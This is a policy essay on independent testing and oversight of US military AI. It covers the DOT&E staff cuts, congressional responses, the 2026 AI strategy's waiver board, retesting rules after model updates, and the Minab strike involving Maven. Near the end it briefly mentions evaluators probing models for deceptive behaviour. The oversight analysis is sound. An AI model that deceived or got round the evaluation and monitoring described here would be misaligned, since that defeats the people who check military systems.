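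The reassuring view was reasonable in May 2025, but it depended on two conditions that have since weakened. The first was that the services' testers would stay strong. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly 10 percent of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. That figure covers every kind of job, so it does not show how many testers left. Warren and Norcross, however, refer to the services reducing their own test capabilities, and ask whether the Pentagon considered this when planning DOT&E's future. The second condition was that testing standards would not be loosened. In December 2025 Congress created the alternative route that lets many software programs skip an initial operational test.

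Nobody has yet traced the failure of a fielded system to the cuts. GAO warned of a risk that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", and Military Times noted that the review contained no confirmed case. This is weak evidence of safety because GAO was writing about a year after the memo and major weapons take years to reach troops, so few systems with thinner oversight can have arrived. Undocumented faults would also be missing from reports. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the faults that troops later find in programs that left the list in 2025 with those in similar programs that stayed on it. For AI software, which reaches troops faster, this might be possible within a few years.

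### Who wanted the cuts

No public evidence shows that suppliers asked for a smaller DOT&E. The reported pressure came from inside the government. Several people familiar with the decision told Albon anonymously that the services had long resented the office, and that a climate of announcing quick successes had made matters worse. They said the final provocation was the office's decision to add Golden Dome, a missile defense project with an estimated cost of $175 billion, to its oversight list. Anonymous accounts of a dispute usually come from one side, but if this account is right, the office lost most of its staff partly because it carried out its oversight duties.

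Warren and Norcross asked how far the services or "defense industry representatives" had helped decide which programs to remove from the list, and requested the names of those involved. They also asked for any analysis by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, because Quade had confirmed to Warren in August 2025 that it took part in the internal review. They set a deadline of August 26, 2026. Five days after that deadline, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) described congressional leaders as demanding answers. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any answers since.

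If the cuts lead a test office to miss a fault in a vehicle detector, the firm that made the detector benefits even if it neither lobbied for the cuts nor knew about the memo. Evidence of lobbying would matter for judging the firms, but the evaluation is equally weak whether or not they lobbied.

### The office for responsible AI

CDAO has a similar shortage, for a different reason. A 2023 memo authorized its 10 responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but GAO found seven empty in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while CDAO reorganized, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

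The Pentagon's council on responsible AI, where offices are supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the Pentagon had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning how others worked while it set up its own oversight. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

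The responsible AI staff are not independent testers, but a service test officer who has never evaluated a language model needs somewhere to ask for help, and DOT&E can now offer less help. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a written charter and to address the staff shortage. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on its AI workforce that were still open in May 2026.

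### Section 904

Congress answered the DOT&E cuts in section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The section does four things:

- The Secretary must make sure that each year's budget request is "sufficient" for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.
- The director may hire federally funded research centers to help plan tests, analyze data and draft reports, and the Secretary must provide enough money for this.
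- The director gets access to the services' approved test plans and strategies in order to review them independently.
- Until September 30, 2027, the Secretary may not close, merge, transfer or weaken seven named test programs. They include the Cyber Assessment Program and a program that studies how well munitions work.

The Secretary can get around the last rule by sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. The rule probably also reduces the $300 million saving, if much of that money was to come from programs like these seven.

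The second provision reverses the memo's ban on contractors, at least for nonprofit centers like those IDA runs. It does not restore any of the lost civilian posts, and the act sets no minimum number, so staffing depends on who decides what is sufficient. Section 139 already entitled the director to "sufficient professional staff" before May 2025, but that did not prevent the cuts. The new duty at least falls on the Secretary, whom members of Congress can ask to defend a particular figure. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's findings show the Pentagon is not meeting the new requirements.

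In the same act, Congress told the director to assess a data and command system for defending the United States against missiles. The system appears to be part of Golden Dome, so if Albon's sources were right, Congress wrote into law the oversight that had provoked the cuts. But it also put a new duty at the top of the director's list, to ensure that operational testing "supports" the objectives of the defense acquisition system. A director can read that as an instruction to test in time to be useful, but a Secretary who wanted to move quickly could also cite it against a director who wanted a longer test.

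### Protecting the office from the next cut

A protected budget is the simplest safeguard. Congress could set the office's funding as a fixed share of defense spending, and 0.03 percent of the fiscal 2027 request would be about $320 million. But more funding does not always lead to more oversight. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more programs on the middle tier pathway, a fast purchasing route, but by February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. A hiring freeze can also leave an office with money it cannot use to hire. In February 2025 Hegseth barred the whole department from filling vacant civilian posts without his approval. Congress would have to exempt test offices from such freezes for a protected budget to have its full effect.

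The Pentagon could fairly object that an office with guaranteed money has little reason to give up work that someone else already does. Congress could partly answer this by having GAO, which is outside the department, review the office's duties every few years and recommend which to drop.

A fixed term would give the director some protection. Section 139 sets no term, so the President can immediately remove a director who reports badly on a favored program. A six-year term, for example, would outlast any one presidential term and give the director less reason to fear the next administration. But the President could still remove the director early unless Congress also limited the grounds for removal, and the courts might not uphold such a limit on an executive official. A fixed term also would not have stopped the May 2025 memo, which left the director's post in place and took away the people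 under it. Restoring the senior deputy posts may be worth more, because career officials stay on when a director leaves. Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a section on the office's deputy directors in the House bill.

Staffing floors address the cuts most directly and are easy to check, but they are also easy to get around. A floor on authorized posts would count CDAO's seven vacant posts as staff. A floor on filled posts could leave the office with 60 people, none of whom understands machine learning. Tying the number of posts to the number of programs would create a worse incentive, to drop programs from the office's list. The office had 126 posts for 265 programs before the cuts, and with 45 posts it could restore that ratio by dropping another 78 programs.

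A minimum staffing level would work better if it counted only filled positions, specified a few skills such as AI and electronic warfare, and came with a rule that DOT&E must tell Congress why it removes any program from oversight. The right number of staff will change over time, partly because software may let one officer read far more test data. Warren and Norcross asked how the Pentagon would measure the office's performance if AI takes over some of its duties. Using AI to make up for a shortage of staff would create a conflict of interest if the model came from a supplier whose products DOT&E also judges.

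Congress could also extend section 904's rule for the seven test programs to cover staff. Before cutting the office's staff by more than, say, a tenth, the Secretary would have to send Congress an explanation and wait 30 days. The law already forbids reducing the Pentagon's civilian workforce without analyzing the effects, but GAO found that the department had no plan to review the impact of the 2025 cuts, so a duty to analyze is weak unless someone outside the department has to receive the analysis first. Hegseth gave the office seven days. A 30-day wait would have given GAO and the armed services committees time to ask which functions were redundant, and to discover that cutting off IDA would also cut off the test data. A Secretary with a good case could still make the cuts, and the rule would not help if a majority in Congress supported them.

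## Reporting the results and deciding whether to field

A test office with enough staff and a clear finding may still have no effect if officials rewrite its report, withhold it, or field the system before receiving it. American law bars officials from rewriting the reports on the largest weapons programs and requires them to wait for those reports before making the main purchasing decision. These rules often don't cover AI systems.

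### The production rule

Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major program that buys a weapon system must finish an initial operational test before it goes beyond low-rate production, the small first run that supplies test equipment and gets the factory working. The Pentagon may not make the final decision to go further until DOT&E's director has sent a report to the Secretary of Defense and the armed services and appropriations committees in Congress have received it. If Congress didn't have to receive the report first, a Secretary could read a damning report, approve production and release the report afterwards.

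The director judges the test as well as the system, so the director would have to report that a test was too short to prove anything, even if the detector did well in it. Since 2006 the law has also required the director to add whatever information on the system's capabilities seems appropriate. The director can therefore report that a detector works over desert but not in snow, which helps a commander more than a yes or no.

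By law, a program can't meet the requirement with an assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents. This could matter for AI agents, because a developer can run an agent through thousands of simulated battles at little cost and may want to count them.

The services can respond to DOT&E's reports but can't change what they say. The director asks each service secretary to comment on the annual report, sets the deadline, and prints the comments in an appendix. A 2017 law also lets a service send Congress its own response to the annual report within 45 days, and a comparison of a new system with the one it replaces. The Army used that kind of comparison to defend the Sergeant York gun. Letting the services reply is a sensible compromise, since Congress can read both the finding and the rebuttal.

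The rule is weaker than it looks, even for hardware. The Pentagon can go ahead despite an unfavorable report, and it can buy a great deal during "low-rate" production, as it did with the F-35.

Software has no production run, so the nearest equivalent to a production limit would be a limit on users or tasks. The vehicle detector might go to one squadron, with an analyst checking every alarm, and spread to other units only after the testers had reported. Section 4171 contains no such limit, and the alternative testing route that Congress created in December 2025 lets many software programs skip the initial test that triggers the rule.

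### The middle tier gap

Programs on the middle tier pathway fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E can still add them to its oversight list, but in February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 middle tier efforts, so the services were running about 95 without DOT&E's supervision.

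DOT&E's action officers told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid certain testing requirements, including live-fire tests, which involve firing real munitions at a system to see how well it and its crew survive. The officers were describing a possibility, not a known case, but a program manager who expects a poor test result has an incentive to choose a pathway that doesn't require anyone outside the service to approve the test plan.

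There are reasons not to put every middle tier effort on the list. Many are prototypes that may never reach troops, and the service test agencies can still examine them. Adding the other 95 would also bring the list to about 268 programs, slightly more than before the 2025 cuts, while the office has roughly a third of its former civilian posts.

GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should require DOT&E to oversee middle tier and classified programs "in some form". That wording would allow a lighter check, such as having DOT&E review a service's plan and raw data without approval power. Congress could also base the oversight requirement on what a system does. A prototype that picks targets for live weapons should get outside review even if it is cheap. Review can probably wait for an expensive radio prototype that stays in a laboratory.

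### The missing annual reports

The public learned of these judgments mainly through DOT&E's annual report. The law requires the report by January 31, but the cover of the fiscal 2025 report is dated March 2026. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The rules that stop other officials from editing DOT&E's reports did not prevent this, because the order came from inside the office.

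Readers now need a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's identity card, which requires an FBI background check. But POGO found on August 17 that the removed files still opened for anyone who knew the exact web address, and it posted its own copies.

The Pentagon's stated reason was that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine unclassified details from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). The argument has some force. One paragraph about a radar fault reveals little, but a language model could quickly read 25 years of reports alongside budget documents and maintenance contracts, and together these might show a pattern.

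However, the old reports had been public for years, so any serious adversary probably has copies already. Removing them hampers journalists, voters and researchers more than a foreign intelligence service. The security argument is stronger for future reports, but an official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft would not say whether the public will see those. DOT&E can already protect sensitive findings by putting them in a classified version.

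POGO says the removal appears to break the law. Two provisions bear on this:

- Section 139 says that if the director sends Congress the annual report in a classified or controlled form, the director must also send a version that is unclassified and carries no limits on distribution. Congress added the part about controlled information, which is not secret but which the government restricts, in December 2022. An attempt to mark the reports as controlled had failed after public criticism.
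- Section 122a of the U.S. Code tells the Pentagon to post reports that the law requires it to send to Congress on a public website, "to the maximum extent practicable".

The statutory text supports POGO less firmly than the history does. Section 139 governs what Congress receives, not what the public can read. Section 122a exempts a report if the Secretary has determined that information in it should stay private in the interest of national security. The Pentagon may have a defense if Secretary Hegseth made such a determination. The statements that POGO and Responsible Statecraft quote don't mention one, and withholding 25 years of reports that earlier officials had cleared for release would be an unusually broad use of the exemption.

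In an August letter published by Warren's office, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Norcross asked the Pentagon what analysis lay behind the removal and when it would restore the reports. Some critics think less was lost than the letter suggests. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already become too vague to show which weapons were doing well.

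Even a vague report matters for AI because Section 139 requires it to assess every waiver of a testing requirement that year, along with any concerns the waiver raised. If the report is withheld from the public, people may not learn which tests officials have decided to skip.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

Waivers are likely to become more common under the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. The Department of War (2026) memorandum tells CDAO to arrange with AI firms for their newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. This deadline is both a fielding timetable and a purchasing criterion, and it applies whether or not anyone has tried the model on military work. The memorandum does not specify what happens if a test is unfinished on the thirtieth day.

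It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate. To help, the under secretary for research and engineering is to run a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements that do not come from statute.

The board can't waive section 4171, because Congress enacted it. But it can waive department policy, which includes the Pentagon's manual on testing AI, its guidebooks, and most of the testing rules for tools too small to be major programs, so it can waive nearly every testing rule that applies to a typical AI purchase. The memorandum doesn't require the board to consult testers first or to publish its waivers. The under secretary who runs the board also supervises CDAO and the officials who oversee developmental testing.

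Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model may do something its users did not intend. The memorandum applies this judgment both to software that summarizes long documents and to software that proposes targets. He may well be right about the summaries, because a bad one usually does little harm and users will notice many of the errors. But an error in proposing targets can kill people before anyone notices.

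Parts of the strategy could help evaluators. It calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from users within days. It also requires program managers to buy systems that other firms can connect to without the main supplier's help. Testers could use the same connections to attach their own recording tools.

The strategy's choice of measures is more doubtful. It says future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Heavy use is weak evidence of quality, because analysts may use a detector because their commander told them to, or because it saves time, even if its results are wrong.

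### Section 1533

Three weeks before the strategy, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to build a common way of assessing AI models. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 creates a team to do this, led by CDAO's chief. The team must set standards for performance, documentation and security, write testing procedures, and make rules on how long an assessment stays valid. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025).

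The other members named in the law are the information and AI chiefs of the services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations), the services' purchasing chiefs, the Pentagon's information chief and the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials buy AI, run it or use it. The law does not name DOT&E or the service test agencies, but the Secretary may add other offices.

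| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | The Secretary sets up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | The Secretary names lead offices for different uses of AI |
| June 1, 2027 | The team finishes its assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | The Secretary finishes assessing all major AI systems |
| December 31, 2030 | The team closes, and another office takes over |

If the law's timetable and the strategy's both hold, the Pentagon will have been fielding models within 30 days of release for almost 17 months before it has a common framework for assessing them. The Secretary must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each of the first four steps, but the law doesn't require those briefings to be public. Outsiders may have no way to follow the team's progress until the framework appears, and perhaps not even then.

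The definition of a "major" AI system is also narrow. A system must have at least 500 users a year and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A program that 40 officers use to choose targets would not qualify, even if its errors could kill many people, but a widely used tool for writing personnel forms might. The definition excludes systems still in research or testing, so a system becomes major only once people are using it. Unlike the production rule, section 1533 does not require a finding before a system is fielded.

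### Whether CDAO can judge what it promotes

CDAO has advantages as the author of a framework. It understands AI better than most test offices do, and because it works with every service, it could replace the services' separate thresholds with a single set. Writing a method is also a different job from grading a product, and an office that wants a technology adopted has some reason to want a method that catches failures before they embarrass it.

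The main argument against CDAO is how its superiors judge it. The AI strategy tells it to measure how fast projects field their systems and to rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. If CDAO writes a demanding framework, or reports that a new model is worse than the old one at some military task, its own figures get worse. CDAO also signed the 2025 agreements with four AI developers, so a poor result for one of their models would reflect badly on CDAO's choice. Its incentives are closer to those of the Gujarat factories that chose their own auditors than to those of the auditors under the reformed terms.

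The law lets the Pentagon divide the work. CDAO's team could write the framework, while service test agencies score the systems on questions that CDAO has not seen. The Secretary could add DOT&E to the team, but DOT&E might later have to criticize rules it had helped write. Making DOT&E an observer with the right to publish a dissent would avoid most of that problem.

A neighboring provision gives some protection to testers outside CDAO. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1507 bars the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, unless he first gives Congress a formal certification. It covers red teams that support operational tests. This preserves some independent expertise in computer security, but not in judging whether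 a model's advice is good.

### The Army's internal warning

Important findings sometimes come from outside a test office. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo about a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control. Anduril, Palantir and other firms were building the network to connect the Army's data, software and AI models on the battlefield. Chiulli was the prototype's authorizing official, the person who decides whether a system is secure enough to operate.

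According to the memo, the Army lacked the visibility and control it needed to keep the platform secure. The memo criticized a seeming "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (quoted in ExecutiveGov). It also warned that an adversary could probably gain lasting access without being noticed, and said the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" (Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

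The public learned of this about a month later, when journalists obtained the memo. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) appeared on October 3, and Palantir's shares fell more than 7 percent that afternoon. The firms and the Army each replied:

- Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said the developers had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development.
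- Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.
- The Army said it had mitigated several of the risks, according to Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

The memo and the replies may all be accurate. The memo's warning covered the whole platform and the third-party applications running on it, so the faults could have been outside Palantir's part. Anduril's point about timing was also reasonable, because a leak usually reveals the worst finding but not the repairs that followed.

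The Army then expanded the program. In March 2026 it gave Anduril a ten-year agreement worth up to $20 billion, and in June it chose the firm to lead the network's common data layer, the software through which its applications and AI models exchange information (DefenseScoop, 2026). In October it awarded Anduril another contract, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, to extend the network to more units (DefenseScoop, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026).

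These awards don't show that the Army ignored the warning. If the Army fixed the faults in a prototype and then bought more of it, early testing worked, and Chiulli's memo probably helped more than a formal report two years later would have. The memo was in plain words and came from someone whose approval the program needed. But the public has only the word of the Army and its suppliers that the faults are gone, and all of them want the program to continue. A short published summary of a retest by people outside the program would be better evidence.

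The Army has since described a more regular process. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials say that security teams continuously scan new software as engineers add it, that every application goes through a risk assessment and a technical review before use, and that Army Cyber Command has assessed the network's defenses alongside its tests. This process addresses much of the complaint about missing oversight, but code scans are meant to detect security flaws and would not reveal that an AI model in the network gives bad advice.

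Officials in Chiulli's position may also have less time to decide in future. The January 2026 strategy lists authorizations to operate among its blockers and calls for other offices to accept one office's authorization quickly. Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 act sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted systems. Deadlines are reasonable, since an official can stall a good system by doing nothing. But if a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked office will let systems through without looking at them. Sending the case to a more senior official instead would mean somebody still has to decide.

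### Retesting after updates

Chiulli's memo described a prototype that was changing week by week, and Anduril defended itself by saying the prototype had already changed. Developers can give the same reply to any finding about AI. Testers need a rule for when a finding no longer applies if it covers only the version they tested.

The safest rule is to test every update as a new product. In the earlier example, testers needed 45 trials without a failure to show 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. If the model changes every month, repeating those trials for each update would take 540 trials a year, or 2,700 if testers covered five kinds of terrain separately.

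How hard it is to run 540 trials depends on the kind of trial. If each one is a recorded clip, a computer can run them all overnight, and most of the work is collecting and labeling fresh video. If each one needs a crew using the system in realistic conditions, monthly retests are probably impossible. The Army took months to complete 51 valid trials of the Sergeant York.

A partial retest lets testers carry over some of the old evidence. Suppose they decide that a trial of the previous version is worth a fraction *w* of a trial of the new one. The 45 old trials then count as 45 × *w*, and the testers need enough new ones to make up the difference:

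new trials per update = 45 × (1 − w)

| Value of an old trial (*w*) | New trials per update | Trials a year with monthly updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 540 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 276 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 108 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 60 |

With fewer new trials, testers are more likely to miss a drop in reliability. Suppose *w* is 0.8 and an update cuts the system's reliability to 80 percent. The chance that all nine new trials succeed is still about 13 percent (0.8⁹). If reliability fell only to 90 percent, the chance would be about 39 percent. Testers would probably catch that smaller drop within a few months, since the chance of three months in a row without a failure is about 6 percent, but troops would be using the weaker version in the meantime.

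The choice of *w* is therefore a judgment about how much the update changed, and the supplier knows the most about that but also has the strongest interest in a high number. Testers who hold a fixed copy of the old version can check the supplier's estimate by running both versions on the same few thousand stored cases and counting how often the answers differ. If a new detector gives the same answers on 99 percent of clips, a high *w* is reasonable. If it differs on 10 percent, the testers should start again, even if the supplier says most of the changes are improvements.

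They could also match the retest to the kind of change:

- After a security patch that leaves the model alone, testers rerun stored cases automatically.
- After a change to the model's standing instructions or safety filters, they rerun the stored cases and add new ones for the tasks it might affect. xAI's change to Grok's instructions shows why a small edit needs more than a glance.
- After new weights, they rerun everything they can automate and repeat a sample of the trials with troops.
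- If the system gets a new task, a new region or more authority to act, they hold a full operational test for that use.

These rules all depend on somebody knowing that a change has happened. An expiry date on test results would also cover changes that nobody announces, such as an agent's growing memory or an enemy repainting its trucks. Each result would list the version and conditions it covers and the date it expires. A result might last a year for a frozen vehicle detector but only a few weeks for an agent with a memory. Section 1533 requires CDAO's team to set time periods for validating models, so the framework due in June 2027 could include expiry dates.

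An expiry date on a test result is useful only if something happens when the date passes. The unit could return to the last version that passed, or limit the system to tasks in which a person checks every answer. A commander might reasonably refuse to lose a tool in the middle of a battle, and could then extend the date in writing for a fixed period and tell the test office why. That would leave the fielding decision with the commander, who is responsible for it, and the evaluation with the testers.

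The 30-day target does not have to prevent retesting. CDAO could offer a new model for office work within 30 days and keep the tested version for targeting until the retest is done. But the strategy says the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", and a program manager who takes that literally will replace the model for every use at once.

### Investigating failures in use

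Some faults will get through any test, so it also matters who investigates when a fielded system is involved in a disaster. The worst recent case is a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published that November, reports that the Maven Smart System helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

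Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

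Palantir may be right. If an old record listed the building as a military site, the software could have passed it along as designed. But an operational test judges a system together with the people and data it depends on. By that standard, a targeting system that puts stale information in front of hurried officers has failed, even if its code has no faults. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is more than one every 90 seconds, but many people work on targets at the same time, so an investigator would need the system's logs to find out how long anyone spent on the school.

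The likely causes need different remedies. If the intelligence was outdated, the Pentagon would need to check the age of its target records. If officers ignored warnings, it would need to change how they respond to them, and if a model ranked the school as a likely target, it would need to retrain and retest the model. Until the Pentagon publishes something, nobody outside can tell which of these remedies it needs or whether it has carried out any of them.

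The people who know most about such a strike are poorly placed to judge it. The command that ordered it would be judging its own officers, the program office wants to keep the system in use, and the supplier wants to sell more of it. Amodei's answer suggests that the developer of a model inside a larger system may not even know whether the model was involved. The Pentagon's Inspector General is independent of the command, and GAO is outside the Pentagon. DOT&E's duties under section 139 of the U.S. Code cover tests rather than combat, but its staff could tell an investigator whether anyone had tested the system with old target data and, if so, what happened.

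An inquiry would go better if some steps were automatic. The military could preserve a system's logs as soon as it learns of a serious incident, before an update or routine deletion destroys them, and notify the test office within a few days. Commanders have good reasons to keep targeting methods secret, and careful investigations of civilian deaths take time, but the military could still publish a short summary of how old the information was, whether a warning appeared and who saw it. Testers would also need the full classified account so that they could add cases like Minab to the next test, such as a former military building that is now a school.

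## Comparing ways to organise independent evaluation

Even with good rules on requirements, contracts and scoring, a military must still decide who employs its evaluators and who can overrule them. The United States could enlarge DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, and give it authority over AI, or move the work to a technical body outside the Pentagon. It could also license private evaluators and pay them from a common fund, station evaluators inside the firms that develop AI, or have two rival teams check each other. Nobody has tried any of these in full on military AI, and much of the evidence therefore comes from nuclear power, airliners, nuclear weapons and commercial AI.

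### A larger DOT&E

Enlarging DOT&E would change American law the least. Congress would restore the posts the office lost in 2025, add staff who understand machine learning, and base the office's oversight on what a system does instead of what it costs. The office would also need the power to limit how many units could use a piece of software before the office had reported on it.

DOT&E's staff already hold security clearances, know the service test agencies and have a legal right to the Pentagon's records. The office has also disagreed with the services before, including over the Sergeant York gun.

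The main weakness of this option is that the Secretary of Defense controls the office's staffing. An office that can block popular software would make more enemies than the present one, and the 2025 staff cuts took effect within days. The office is also small. If each of the Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI took a tenth of one officer's year, it would need about 38 people for AI alone. In January 2026 it had 45 civilian posts for all its work, so it would have to leave the low-risk uses to others.

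### A technical body outside the Pentagon

The usual argument for moving evaluation out of the Pentagon is that an organization can't fairly judge what it also promotes. The United States acted on this argument in nuclear power. A 1954 law had the Atomic Energy Commission both encourage private firms to build reactors and license those reactors as safe. By the early 1970s its critics included scientists in its own laboratories, who questioned its emergency cooling rules at public hearings. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

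The split ended the formal conflict, but the old commission's habits lasted longer, partly because many of the regulator's staff came from it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator. Other critics think the regulator became too cautious, since it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful reactors. Congress sided with them in 2024, when it told the regulator not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. Nobody can say how much safer the split made American reactors, because there is no comparable case in which the old commission was kept. The regulator's formal independence also did not stop the President from firing one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

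The 1974 law left nuclear weapons work with the agency that promoted nuclear energy. Congress did not create an outside check on the safety of the weapons plants until 1988, when it set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's staff have access to secret sites. The board normally cannot give orders, but the energy secretary must answer its recommendations in writing. A similar board for military AI could examine secret systems while commanders still decided whether to field them, and a defense secretary who rejected its advice would have to explain why.

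The United States has a small technical body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements in 2024 that let it test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It buys no weapons, and it probably knows language models better than most military testers do. But developers joined voluntarily, and CAISI has no general authority over what the Pentagon buys. It also has a milder version of the conflict at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. When the commerce secretary renamed CAISI in 2025, he gave it the job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation as well as testing models.

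Britain's Ministry of Defence has kept responsibility for AI inside the department. Its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI from design to retirement. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for its AI, and the riskiest projects need approval from senior officials or ministers. These rules make it clear who is accountable for a bad system, but they do less to make evaluation independent, because the responsible officers belong to the organizations that want the AI.

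The ministry went further with aircraft after a Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave criticized the safety case that BAE Systems had written for the plane. He also criticized QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, for approving the work without having read BAE's reports. The ministry then created the Military Aviation Authority, which sits inside the department but outside the chain of people who buy and operate aircraft. Britain could set up something similar for AI. Every arrangement that relies on outside evaluators runs the risk seen with QinetiQ, that an adviser with no stake in the product may still not do the work.

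### Licensed evaluators and a common fund

Governments can also leave the testing to private organizations and control who does it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan. A public or nonprofit body would license evaluators and inspect their work. A separately governed fund would collect fees from AI companies, choose a licensed evaluator for each job and pay it. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run the fund.

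Each evaluation would start with a written plan naming the version of the system, its intended use and the evidence the evaluator needs. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator could make a binding decision. If the company never provided the evidence, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company would gain little by withholding it. The company could dispute the findings before a second panel, which the fund would pay from a protected reserve. The public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. A pass would apply only to the version, users and setting that the evaluator examined.

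Kalkar and colleagues want the fund because letting companies choose their evaluators has failed before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. They cite two precedents for compulsory fees. American public companies pay for the board that inspects their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees toward government reviews of their products. Neither precedent covers the whole plan, because public companies still pick their own auditors and the officials who review drugs work for the government. The closest test of a central pool that assigns private evaluators is the Gujarat experiment, where the pool was one of four changes that together led auditors to report far more truthfully.

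The plan would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A Pentagon version would probably have disqualified Scale AI from its 2024 testing contract.

American states have begun to pass laws on independent evaluation, but most of them leave it voluntary.

| 2026 state law | What it sets up | Is evaluation compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State approval for evaluators by 2028, and a register of AI auditors by 2029 | No |
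| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot with up to five approved evaluators | No, but a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Yes, for large developers of the most advanced models |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of whether such evaluators would be useful | No |

Illinois requires its auditors to be financially independent of the developers, but none of the laws, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, creates a common fund. In Congress, a discussion draft from June 2026 would have CAISI license evaluators to audit advanced models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing. Both proposals address catastrophic risks from general-purpose models, so they would do little to establish whether a particular military system works, such as a vehicle detector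 in snow.

The plan comes from people whose organizations work on AI evaluation and could gain from a law that created demand for it. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet settled how to certify an AI evaluator and that many methods still need validation. The few qualified people often share professional and social circles with the developers' staff, so most applicants to a licensing body might already know the people they would judge.

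### Evaluators inside the developer

Some faults start long before a model is finished. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on a finished model could not have caught several recent incidents. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can follow training as it happens, read internal records and question the engineers.

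Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an access arrangement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

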